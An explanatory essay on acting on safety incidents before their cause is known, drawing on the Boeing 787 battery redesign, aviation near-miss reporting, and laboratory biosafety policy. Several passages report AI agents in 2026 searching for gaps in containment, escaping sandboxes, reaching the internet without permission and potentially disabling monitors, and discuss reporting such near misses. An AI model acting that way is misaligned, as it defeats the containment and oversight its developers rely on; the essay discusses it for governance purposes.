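Boeing's 787 was one of the first airliners to rely on large lithium-ion batteries, which hold more energy for their weight than older types but can overheat and burn. Each aircraft has two identical eight-cell batteries. The main battery supplies power on the ground and backup power in the air, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. During certification, Boeing estimated that a cell would overheat and vent its contents about once in 10 million flight hours.

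On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found flames at the auxiliary battery. On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 climbing over Japan. The crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, where four people suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The world's 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Boston fire.

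Both Japanese airlines stopped flying the 787 that day, before any regulator told them to. The FAA then grounded the American aircraft, and authorities elsewhere grounded theirs. Fifty aircraft stayed on the ground for about three months while Boeing redesigned the battery. The FAA approved Boeing's plan on 12 March and the finished design on 19 April. Its order letting modified aircraft fly again took effect on 26 April. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that investigators were still looking for the cause when the fleet began to return.

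Larry Loftis, who ran Boeing's 787 division, said of the battery failures that "it is possible we will never know the root cause", according to the BBC's *Dreamliner*. He said the industry's best practice in such cases was to address all the potential causes. The FAA (2013) noted in its order that neither the American nor the Japanese investigators had determined why the batteries failed. The order required changes in three layers, and a third battery failure tested them within nine months.

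| Purpose of the layer | Main changes | Result at Narita, January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a cell from failing | Electrical insulation around each cell; locking nuts against loose connections; better drainage; a narrower voltage range; stricter factory tests | Failed: one cell overheated |
| Stop the failure from spreading | More insulation between cells; heat-resistant sleeves on the wiring; vents in the battery case | Worked: the other seven cells kept their voltage |
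| Protect the aircraft if the battery fails | A sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct that vents smoke and gas outside | Worked: no damage beyond the enclosure |

The first layer is a set of fixes for specific possible causes. Condensation might have caused a short circuit, for example, so Boeing improved the drainage, and a loose terminal might have overheated, so it added locking nuts. The steel enclosure does not depend on any of these theories being right.

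Boeing also tested the enclosure in a way that did not depend on the cause of the failures. Mike Sinnett, the 787's chief engineer, described the test at a June 2013 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned From the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013). Boeing had narrowed the possible causes to four or five, but its engineers could not make a cell fail as violently as the two in January had. On an aircraft with its engines running, they therefore wrapped a heater around one cell and put in about 30% more energy than the cell holds when fully charged. The battery went on supplying power for the next hour. Sinnett admitted that the test was harsher than anything likely to happen in service. The engineers had to make it that harsh because they had no known cause to reproduce.

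Boeing spent more than 200,000 engineering hours on the redesign, and the FAA put the cost of modifying each aircraft at about $465,000. But the alternative was to keep the whole fleet grounded, and the final reports show how long that might have lasted.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), published 20 months after the Takamatsu landing, concluded that an internal short circuit had probably overheated one cell, but could not identify what had caused the short circuit. The NTSB reached the same conclusion about the Boston fire two months later. It had ruled out overcharging and several other possible causes, and its investigators had seen manufacturing problems at the battery factory that could lead to short circuits, including metal particles from welding and wrinkles in the cells' electrodes. But heat had destroyed the evidence that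 might have linked any of these problems to the fire. If regulators had insisted on a root cause before letting the 787 fly again, it would still have been grounded after both reports.

The investigations were still worthwhile because they explained why one bad cell had ruined all eight. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and the damage did not spread. Boeing relied on that result when it judged that a failure would stay within one cell. But the battery in the test lacked the grounding wire it would have on an aircraft. When the Japanese investigators repeated the test with the wire attached, the whole battery overheated.

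The redesigned battery failed for the first time on 14 January 2014, when a technician saw white smoke under a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport, near Tokyo. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) judged that the second and third layers had worked as intended and that the aircraft could have kept flying safely. The bureau's experts examined metal particles, lithium deposits, wrinkles, leaks and cold weather as possible causes, but could not confirm any of them.

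It is less clear whether the first layer achieved anything. The fleet had two battery failures in about its first 52,000 hours and one in roughly the next 200,000. The later failure rate was much lower, but three failures are very few to judge from. If the changes had made no difference, there would still be about a one in nine chance that at most one of the three would fall in the later period.

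More failures followed. *Boeing Dreamliner's Lithium-Ion Battery Fails On United Flight To Paris* (Negroni, 2017) reports that the main battery overheated on a United Airlines 787 approaching Paris on 13 November 2017, and lists a Qatar Airways flight that diverted in October 2014. Negroni argues that the 787 still flies with an undiagnosed problem because the enclosure left the battery itself unchanged. The cause is indeed undiagnosed, but Boeing had changed the battery's insulation, wiring and charging as well as its housing, and an overheated battery that forces a diversion is a much smaller problem than a fire in the air. After Narita, the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau considered the aircraft safe but asked Boeing to keep studying the possible causes and to make the cells more reliable.

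The 787 was an unusually good candidate for this approach because a battery is a small object in a known place, and designers can surround it with steel. Unlike a battery, an AI agent may search for a gap in its containment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 and again in September, after the company had strengthened its barriers. Containment for AI therefore needs repeated testing by something at least as capable as the system inside, and a developer should not assume that containment will always remove the same share of the loss.

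Some harms also have no obvious equivalent of the steel box. For suicides after chatbot use, the closest measure is a referral to a crisis line, which leaves much of the danger in place.

### Flight 514 and the warning that stayed at one airline

Containment turns some accidents into near misses, as it did at Narita. Other near misses are due to luck. Both kinds give an industry a chance to act before anyone is hurt, provided the people who could act hear about them.

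On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong winds. When a controller cleared the crew for the approach, they took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which had recently set up an internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. But no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines, and TWA's pilots never received it.

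The NTSB's members later split over the cause. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, while the dissenters put more of the responsibility on air traffic control. Pilots could have been warned in October without anyone settling that question, because they needed to know only that a crew had descended too early on this approach and nearly hit the ground.

The FAA's response to the crash also largely did not depend on the cause. It soon required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the terrain. The alarm helps whether the pilot has misread a chart or the controller has given a poor instruction.

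### How NASA collects near misses

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, because NASA had technical expertise and no power to punish anyone. NASA has received reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

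Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and others can report anything they consider a hazard. They write their names and contact details on a separate strip of the form. At least two analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter to ask what happened. The analysts then return the strip as proof of submission and keep no copy. Before adding the report to a public database, they remove the names of people and companies and make details such as the date less precise.

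Reporters also get limited protection from the FAA. If a pilot breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection has several exceptions:

- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not have involved a crime or an accident, and NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names attached.
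- It must not reveal that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
- The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

Under these conditions, pilots benefit from reporting honest mistakes promptly, which is probably one reason the system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It has received more than two million since it began.

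When analysts read about a serious hazard, they send an alert to whoever can deal with it, such as an FAA office, an airport or a manufacturer. The alert describes what people have reported. NASA does not verify the account, determine the cause or tell the recipient what to change. A few reports from pilots who confused two runway signs are enough to make an airport look at its signs, even if tiredness might explain each mistake.

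The drawback of this speed is that nobody can tell from the reports how common a hazard is. People report what they notice and what they worry about, so a rise in reports about one airport may mean only that its pilots have started talking to each other. It is also hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, navigation and training all improved during the same decades.

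No single reporting system captures every incident. Wei and Heim found that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of workers. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's databases. Most of those reports come through one main channel, but at least ten other sources contribute, sometimes adding details about a collision the FAA already knew of.

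### People often take comfort from a near miss

Knowing about a near miss does not guarantee caution. The business researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), partly because of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier launches without destroying one, and NASA's managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth.

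In one experiment, students and NASA staff read about a manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. One group read that the mission succeeded. Another read that a design flaw nearly ruined it, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be well placed relative to the sun. A third read that the same flaw destroyed the mission because the spacecraft was badly placed. The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants judged the manager who was saved by luck about as favourably as the one whose mission succeeded, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

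In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary rover on Mars and, when a dust storm was likely, had to decide whether to drive on or stop and protect the wheels. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on than those who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses made the risk feel smaller, even when people did not change their estimate of the odds.

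If nobody knows the odds, it is reasonable to take some comfort from each storm that does no damage, because it is weak evidence that storms are less dangerous than people feared. Taking comfort is a mistake when the odds are known, or when only luck prevented the damage. A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people relax when an account of a near miss stresses that nothing bad happened, but take more precautions when it stresses how close the disaster came.

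OpenAI's staff may have made the first kind of judgement in 2026, when they saw an agent reach the internet without permission in May and let the tests continue in June. The company's account doesn't prove that the harmless outcome in May reassured anyone, but the experiments would lead us to expect that it did.

Carl Macrae, a British researcher on safety and risk, describes a different failure in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016). England's national system was collecting well over a million reports a year from health care, but Macrae argues that health care had copied aviation's collection of reports and neglected the work that should follow. Managers treated the number of reports as a measure of safety or openness, although it is a poor measure of either. Many reports described familiar problems that nobody then investigated, and staff who never saw a change had little reason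 to report again. Macrae points out that aviation safety teams start an inquiry from a report and then check whether the people responsible have acted.

Macrae's criticism is about what organisations do with reports, so near-miss reporting could still work. But the criticism shows that a legislature could pass a reporting law, receive thousands of forms, and prevent very little.

### Whether stricter rules deter reports

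If every report leads to a stricter rule, people may stop reporting. The best evidence concerns punishment. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked penalties if they reported their own errors, and newspapers could obtain the reports. Denmark then passed a law that made reporting compulsory and confidential and protected those who reported from punishment. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 from controllers in the year after, according to Naviair's Peter Majgård Nørbjerg in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003).

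Part of that increase must be due to the new legal duty, and nobody can separate the two effects. But flying in Denmark cannot have become 65 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the additional events would have happened under the old law too, without anyone learning from them.

Safety specialists call the principle behind the Danish law "just culture". Under it, an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes that others with the same training might have made, but punishes recklessness, deliberate violations and sabotage. A complete amnesty would also protect a pilot who flew drunk, and would soon lose public support. European aviation law adopted just culture in 2014.

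The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning fault, and a US statute bars people from using its reports as evidence when they sue for damages. Without that rule, a manufacturer's lawyers would have good reason to discourage its engineers from speaking freely to the board.

Just culture addresses only part of the worry, because it protects individuals from punishment but does not reduce the burden of a new rule. An engineer who reports that an agent tried to leave its sandbox may face no discipline, yet the report might require the company to do three months of testing. Managers who expect that will find ways to discourage reports or to define the event as not reportable. Direct evidence on how often this happens is scarce, so the best guide is the incentives.

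If a regulator imposes a €10 million safeguard only on the company that reported the near miss, that company pays €10 million for being honest, and its rivals gain an advantage. Imposing the safeguard on all five companies that run similar tests removes that advantage, though the reporting company still pays. The company may even want its rivals to adopt a precaution it has already decided to take. General safeguards are easier than targeted fixes to extend to other companies, because a rule that corrects one company's training method may not apply to another's.

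The body that receives incident reports can also be separate from the one that makes the rules. In aviation, NASA receives reports and can warn an airport the same week, while the FAA decides later, on wider evidence, whether to change the rules. People who report a hazard then know that one report will probably lead to a warning, and that a costly rule will follow only if the hazard keeps appearing. But if an event reveals an immediate danger to the public, the report should go directly to a regulator.

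### Near-miss reporting for AI

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed a division of this kind for the United States in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a national database to which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily.

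Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that broad requirements would burden companies and might produce little useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. The Future Society's Caroline Jeanmarie replied that a company could use its participation to show a court that it had acted responsibly. That may be true of a company that responds well to a near miss, but if a company reported one and then did nothing, the report would be strong evidence against it. A legal protection like the NTSB's would therefore be more reliable.

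Thierer's worry about volume is reasonable too, given Macrae's account of hospitals. AI agents can run thousands of tests a day, and monitors may block many attempts at forbidden actions. A scheme that required a form for each would overwhelm its analysts. It could instead require summaries of routine cases and full reports of new kinds, such as the first time an agent uses a shared service to communicate with other agents.

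In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien want standard procedures for reporting incidents that involve models a company uses only internally. They think the intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws in California, New York and Illinois. They also suggest that Congress ask AI companies how often in the past year an internal model exceeded its authorised limits, for instance by leaving a sandbox or disabling a monitor, and how many of those events the company disclosed. The answers would give a first estimate of how many near misses go unreported.

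Copying NASA's system would be harder in AI than these proposals imply. Hundreds of airlines fly similar aircraft, so an analyst can hide who sent a report by removing the airline's name. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a report that an agent had taken control of a particular kind of research cluster might identify the company, and perhaps the team. If analysts removed enough detail to prevent that, other developers might not learn what to check.

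Existing collections of AI incidents are much smaller than NASA's and contain different information. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studies the AI Incident Database, which takes aviation as its model. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, mostly from the news and trade press. NASA receives about that many first-hand reports every few weeks. The database accepts near misses, but an event that hurt nobody and stayed inside a company rarely makes the news.

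The press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors have tried to get it from the companies involved, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had any official response. Richards and colleagues contrast this with Macrae's study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk because official investigators had examined that crash and published their findings.

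The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information available up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own tests and find intrusions, weeks before OpenAI published a technical explanation of why its agents had escaped. OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs on 26 May. With a working system, an alert that week could have prompted the same search almost two months earlier.

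## Whether disputes over cause stall reform: laboratory safety

Laboratory safety is a good test of whether disputes over cause stall reform, because nobody has proved how some of the most serious suspected laboratory accidents happened, or even that they happened. In the United States, the argument over the origin of COVID-19 has made cooperation on laboratory safety harder. But governments have often tightened the rules without settling the cause, and several of the longest delays happened for other reasons.

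### Reporting before the cause is known

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American work with certain especially dangerous germs and toxins, such as Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of them. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, even if nothing escapes the laboratory.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires a laboratory that discovers a release to notify the authorities immediately. The laboratory must name the germ, estimate how much escaped and where, and give the number of people who may have been exposed, but it does not have to give the cause. A longer form is due within seven days. According to the official instructions, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)*, the laboratory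 states on this form whether it has begun an internal investigation and describes any root cause it has found, so it can complete the form while the cause is still unknown.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, has separate guidelines for experiments with altered or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022) gives laboratories 30 days to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations. They must report an accident at once if it clearly exposed someone in a moderate-containment laboratory, or if it may have exposed someone in a laboratory at the two highest containment levels. NIH expects the report to explain the cause, but a laboratory can say it does not know yet. The University of Utah's form for researchers includes a question about whether anyone has identified a root cause.

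Canada more clearly separates reporting an incident from explaining it. Since late 2015, laboratories licensed to handle human pathogens have had to notify the Public Health Agency of Canada of exposures and infections "without delay". A follow-up report is due 15 days later for the most dangerous agents and 30 days later for others. Laboratories list one or more root causes in the follow-up.

| | US Select Agent Program | NIH guidelines | Laboratory Incident Notification Canada |
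|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Theft, loss or release of a listed germ or toxin | Significant accidents, illnesses, problems and violations in research with altered or synthetic genetic material | Exposures and infections; also missing pathogens and accidental releases |
| Deadline | Immediate notice; full form within 7 days | 30 days; immediate for certain exposures | Without delay; follow-up within 15 or 30 days |
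| Must the laboratory state a cause? | Not in the notice; in the form, only if it has found one | Expected, but it may still be unknown | Not in the notice; expected in the follow-up |
| What the public sees | Annual report with national totals | No regular annual total; some individual reports, through records requests | Annual article with totals and common root causes |
| Annual figures | 2024: 273 releases, 9 losses, no thefts | None published regularly | Roughly 40 to 90 exposure incidents a year from 2018 to 2021 |

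NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a broader policy on biohazards in general. The accompanying draft form (NIH, 2026) would require laboratories to report events including exposures, failed decontamination, broken equipment and loss of containment. Unlike the deception by a model that California's SB 53 covers, these events can be recognised without knowing why they happened.

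### What the figures cannot show

The American total of 273 releases is a poor measure of safety at research laboratories, because 190 of the reports to the Federal Select Agent Program came from laboratories not registered with it. A hospital laboratory, for example, may handle a patient's sample on an open bench and only later discover that it contains a listed germ. After releases in 2024, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, and 876 of them worked at unregistered laboratories. None of the releases made anyone ill. As with pilots' reports to NASA, a higher total next year would not necessarily mean more danger, since hospitals might have seen more patients with rare infections.

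Registered laboratories reported 83 releases, a little under one for every hundred people with permission to work with the listed agents. This rate is a fairer measure, but it does not show how often those people handle the agents, and it leaves out accidents that nobody noticed or reported. Canada's articles compare incidents with the number of licences, which has the same weakness, since a licence may cover anything from a small room to a large institute.

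The program also states that work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness among the general public since 2003. This is good evidence that ordinary accidents rarely spread disease to the public, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if these laboratories had a 13% chance of starting an outbreak each year, they would have about a 5% chance of going 22 years without one. The record also leaves out research on unlisted germs. Undark's *Amid the Turmoil of Covid, Biosafety Legislation Gets Political* explains that some work on dangerous influenza strains and coronaviruses came only under the NIH guidelines, and that a privately funded laboratory working on an unlisted germ might face no oversight at all.

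National totals also do little to help one laboratory learn from another. The University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston publishes a yearly summary of its incidents, and Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* (2025) describes one of the three incidents from 2024. A worker had been handling a guinea pig infected with Chapare virus, which causes a deadly fever. While uncapping a new needle, the worker pushed it through two layers of glove and into a finger, but was not infected. Other laboratories can review how their staff uncap needles without knowing whether this worker was tired, badly trained or unlucky.

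Few institutions volunteer details of their accidents. In 2022, a Kansas state senator proposed that a new federal laboratory keep a public list of its accidents and near misses. Officials at Kansas State University objected that this would "create a sense of danger that does not exist".

### The 1977 influenza

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. Viruses of this type had disappeared from people 20 years earlier. Influenza mutates constantly, so a virus that had been circulating unnoticed should have changed a great deal. This one was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, and the obvious explanation was that it had been stored in a freezer since then.

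In 2015, biosecurity researchers Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall compared the possible explanations. They considered a biological weapon unlikely, and a vaccine trial more likely than a simple laboratory accident. Those running the trial may have given people a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough, or deliberately infected volunteers to test a vaccine. A Chinese virologist had reportedly described such a trial on several thousand military recruits. No government has released records that would confirm it.

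The episode does not seem to have produced any major safety rule. Doubt about the cause may have been part of the reason, since experts who met at the World Health Organization ruled out laboratory contamination in 1978, largely because the laboratories concerned said they had not been working with the virus. But there were other obstacles. Most people over about 25 had some immunity from the 1950s, so the disease was fairly mild and there was little public demand for an inquiry. The relevant records were in China and the Soviet Union, and no outside body could compel either government to produce them.

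The suspected cause also mattered to the choice of remedy. In the 2010s, critics of experiments that make viruses more dangerous cited the 1977 influenza outbreak as a warning. Rozo and Gronvall objected that a failed vaccine trial would be little evidence of how dangerous those experiments are. Stricter rules for vaccine trials might have prevented the outbreak, but a ban on enhancing viruses would not have prevented it if the virus was an ordinary one stored in a freezer.

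### Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock, on a farm in Surrey. The strain dated from 1967 and was not known to be circulating in animals anywhere, but laboratories a few miles away at Pirbright were using it. The site's two main operators were the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer.

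The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains into the soil, and that builders' lorries had then probably carried contaminated mud past the first farm. Merial and the institute both sent waste through the same drainage system. Merial was the more likely source because it had been growing far more of the virus, but the investigators could not prove which of them had released it.

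Officials did not need to settle that question to repair the drains, because sound drains would contain the virus whichever laboratory it came from. The environment department, Defra, also had a conflict of interest, because it licensed and inspected the site while paying for much of the institute's work. A government review recommended in December 2007 that HSE take over inspection, and ministers agreed. Ending that conflict would have been worthwhile even if a third explanation had turned out to be right.

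In November 2007, live virus probably entered the repaired drains from Merial's plant again, this time because of a faulty valve. The government told Parliament that the virus had stayed inside the system. Like the Boeing 787's steel battery enclosure, the drains contained a hazard after another part failed.

Pirbright was an easy case in several respects. The strain pointed to a single site within days, investigators could inspect it freely, and the remaining doubt was narrow. Repairing a drain was also cheap compared with an outbreak that halted livestock exports. Even so, the most damaging delay came before the accident. The operators and Defra had known for years that the pipes needed work but had not agreed on who would pay for it.

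### Does the origin of COVID-19 matter?

The origin of COVID-19 is much less certain. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or escaped during research there. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological threats at George Mason University, thought a natural origin most likely but could not rule out a laboratory. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *Origins of COVID-19* (Koblentz, 2024), he blamed the uncertainty partly on China's lack of transparency. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, a WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not exclude a laboratory because China had not provided the information the group needed.

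At the hearing where Koblentz testified, Senator Mitt Romney asked why people put so much energy into the question of COVID-19's origin. He thought governments already knew what to do, since either origin was possible. He was in effect asking for measures that did not depend on the cause, and Reason's *In Congress, Debate Rages About How To Prevent the Next Lab Leak* quotes the two he named, "clean up the wet markets" and "tighten the labs".

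The argument is strongest for inexpensive measures. Suppose a laboratory origin for COVID-19 would mean expecting another such pandemic every 25 years, each costing $10 trillion, for an average loss of $400 billion a year. If better training and inspection cost $2 billion a year and prevented a tenth of that loss, the action threshold would be a probability of laboratory origin of 2 / (0.1 × 400), or 5%. A ban on a whole field of research might prevent half of the loss but cost $100 billion a year by slowing progress on vaccines, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

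Under these invented figures, someone who thinks a laboratory origin is 20% likely and someone who thinks it is 90% likely should both support the inspections, though they would disagree about the ban. The calculation understates the case for inspections, because laboratories could cause the next pandemic even if they did not cause this one.

Koblentz also preferred to plan for future pandemics whatever their origin, but he still thought origins mattered. He told the senators that failing to find the cause of an accident makes similar accidents harder to prevent, both at the same laboratory and elsewhere. One of his examples was the anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators in 2001. After investigators identified Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, as the culprit, the government adopted rules that put more emphasis on threats from a laboratory's own staff.

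Congress passed the law behind the present Select Agent Program in 2002, six years before the FBI publicly named Bruce Ivins as its suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Congress could require laboratories to register, screen their staff and report losses without knowing who had sent the letters. The more specific rules came after the FBI named him. An unproven cause may therefore delay targeted rules but not general ones.

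The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a different reason to care about the pandemic's origin in his Marginal Revolution post *What Follows from Lab Leak?*. He argues that the more likely a laboratory origin is, the more pandemics everyone should expect in the future. Natural pandemics were already a familiar risk, so one more changes the estimate little, but a pandemic caused by research would reveal a relatively new risk. He estimates that 500 to 1,000 laboratories could make a virus as deadly as the one that causes COVID-19.

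Suppose a century of records contains four natural pandemics. A fifth raises the estimated rate from four to five per century. But if laboratories have been modifying viruses in the relevant way for only 25 years, one pandemic from them suggests a rate of about four per century, where people had previously assumed almost none. Even a one in four chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would then add about one expected pandemic per century, about the same increase as if we knew its origin was natural. A rate based on one event is too uncertain to take literally, but the direction of Tabarrok's argument seems right.

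Tabarrok would have international inspectors make surprise visits to high-security laboratories, and would move risky experiments out of laboratories with weaker containment. He would also have journals refuse papers from researchers who had worked under unsuitable conditions. Some of these steps are cheap enough to justify even if the probability of a laboratory leak is low, so Romney could support them without accepting Tabarrok's argument. The probability matters more when governments decide how much to spend on laboratory safety rather than on markets and wildlife, or whether to restrict research that has real benefits.

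Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, replied to Romney that scientists had successfully resisted regulation for two decades, and that politicians would overcome this resistance only after acknowledging a "very real possibility" of a laboratory origin. On this view, a good remedy can go unadopted for years because nobody feels enough pressure to act.

### How the dispute became partisan

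Undark's account of the first two years of the pandemic partly supports Ebright, since suspicion about Wuhan brought laboratory safety far more attention. But that attention came mostly from Republicans. In March 2021 three members of Congress, none of them Democrats, wrote to NIH about the coronavirus research it had supported in Wuhan. That October Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, proposed a moratorium on research that enhances influenza and coronaviruses. All ten of his co-sponsors were Republicans, as were all the co-sponsors of a bill to have government auditors examine NIH's funding of such research.

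A moratorium is likely to divide people who disagree about the origin, because it is expensive if the suspicion is wrong. But even the audit attracted no Democrats, though it would cost little and be useful to anyone who wanted to know whether NIH was supervising its grants properly. This suggests that the parties were no longer judging proposals only by their costs and benefits. Many Republicans had tied the issue to attacks on Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, and some researchers who had long wanted reform were uncomfortable with their new allies. Koblentz worried at the time that this "hyper-partisan polarization" would make it harder to turn concern into effective policy.

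Congress still passed some reforms. In March 2022 Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, introduced the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which included research on safety practices and new requirements for reporting accidents. Congress enacted a version of it that December as part of a large spending law. Legislators could support these provisions without agreeing about Wuhan, which may be why this bill passed and the other two did not.

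Reform was also slow before the dispute over the pandemic's origin, so the dispute does not fully explain the delay. At a hearing in 2017, the Republican Morgan Griffith complained that each accident led to news stories, outrage and short-term reform, and then the same thing happened again. Diana DeGette, a Democrat, shared his concern. Despite this agreement, and with no pandemic's origin in dispute, Congress did not create the single independent regulator that some experts wanted. Koblentz offered a simpler explanation, that politicians do not win elections by improving laboratory safety.

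### American rules on risky research, 2014 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses after a series of mishaps in federal laboratories that year. Staff at one laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, another laboratory shipped a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu, and someone found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

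Within months, investigators had explained much of what went wrong, and none of the mishaps involved a gain-of-function experiment. The mishaps showed that good laboratories make mistakes, so people worried about what a mistake with an enhanced virus could do. The pause was therefore a precaution against an accident that had not happened, and doubt about the cause of a past one neither prompted nor delayed it.

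The years of the pause were spent mainly on weighing the benefits and dangers of the research. The next administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals. According to Reason, both policies had the same weakness, because they let NIH decide which of the experiments it funded needed outside review. Under the 2017 framework, NIH sent only three proposals to its parent department. No one needed to explain an accident to see this conflict of interest, or Defra's at Pirbright.

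The COVID-19 dispute drew attention to a failure of oversight at NIH. The agency had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, for work that included making hybrid SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. When NIH learned of these viruses, it kept funding the work without sending it for further review. Even people who doubt that the pandemic began in a laboratory have called this a weakness. An inquiry into a suspected cause can uncover a fault worth repairing even if the suspicion is wrong.

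In May 2024 the Biden administration published a new policy that covered more germs and gave clearer instructions about when to send a proposal for higher review. The argument over Wuhan was probably one reason for it. Koblentz welcomed the clearer instructions but told Reason that researchers and funders still had "a lot of latitude". Tabarrok overlooked this policy when he later complained that biosafety regulation had not changed at all since the pandemic, although he wrote before it could have had much effect. In *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a report for Congress, Kuiken (2024) listed several options for legislators, including waiting to see how agencies applied the policy.

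The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days after the order and planned to suspend existing projects.

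In April 2025 the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. It then missed its own deadline of early September 2025 for the new policy. One critic told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay, and the responsible office did not reply to the magazine's questions. The administration released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. Confidence about the cause may have helped to produce the order, but it did not prevent the delay.

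The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If an experiment might fall into that category, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. If a project unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

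Earlier American policies started from a list of germs. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this one as a move to judging research by its possible consequences instead. That should help with a virus nobody has listed yet, but it leaves more to judgement. In Infection Control Today (2026), one expert asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. NIH's three referrals are a reasonable answer if the new body is more independent of the agencies that set it up than NIH was of its own grants.

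The policy does not mention COVID-19. It bans dangerous experiments because of the harm they could cause, so the ban would make equal sense if the pandemic had begun at a market. Suspicion about Wuhan fits better with a second ban, on funding research in "countries of concern", though general security worries could also explain that one.

The new system is not yet complete. The policy called for the review body by October 2026 and for detailed guidance to institutions by November. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

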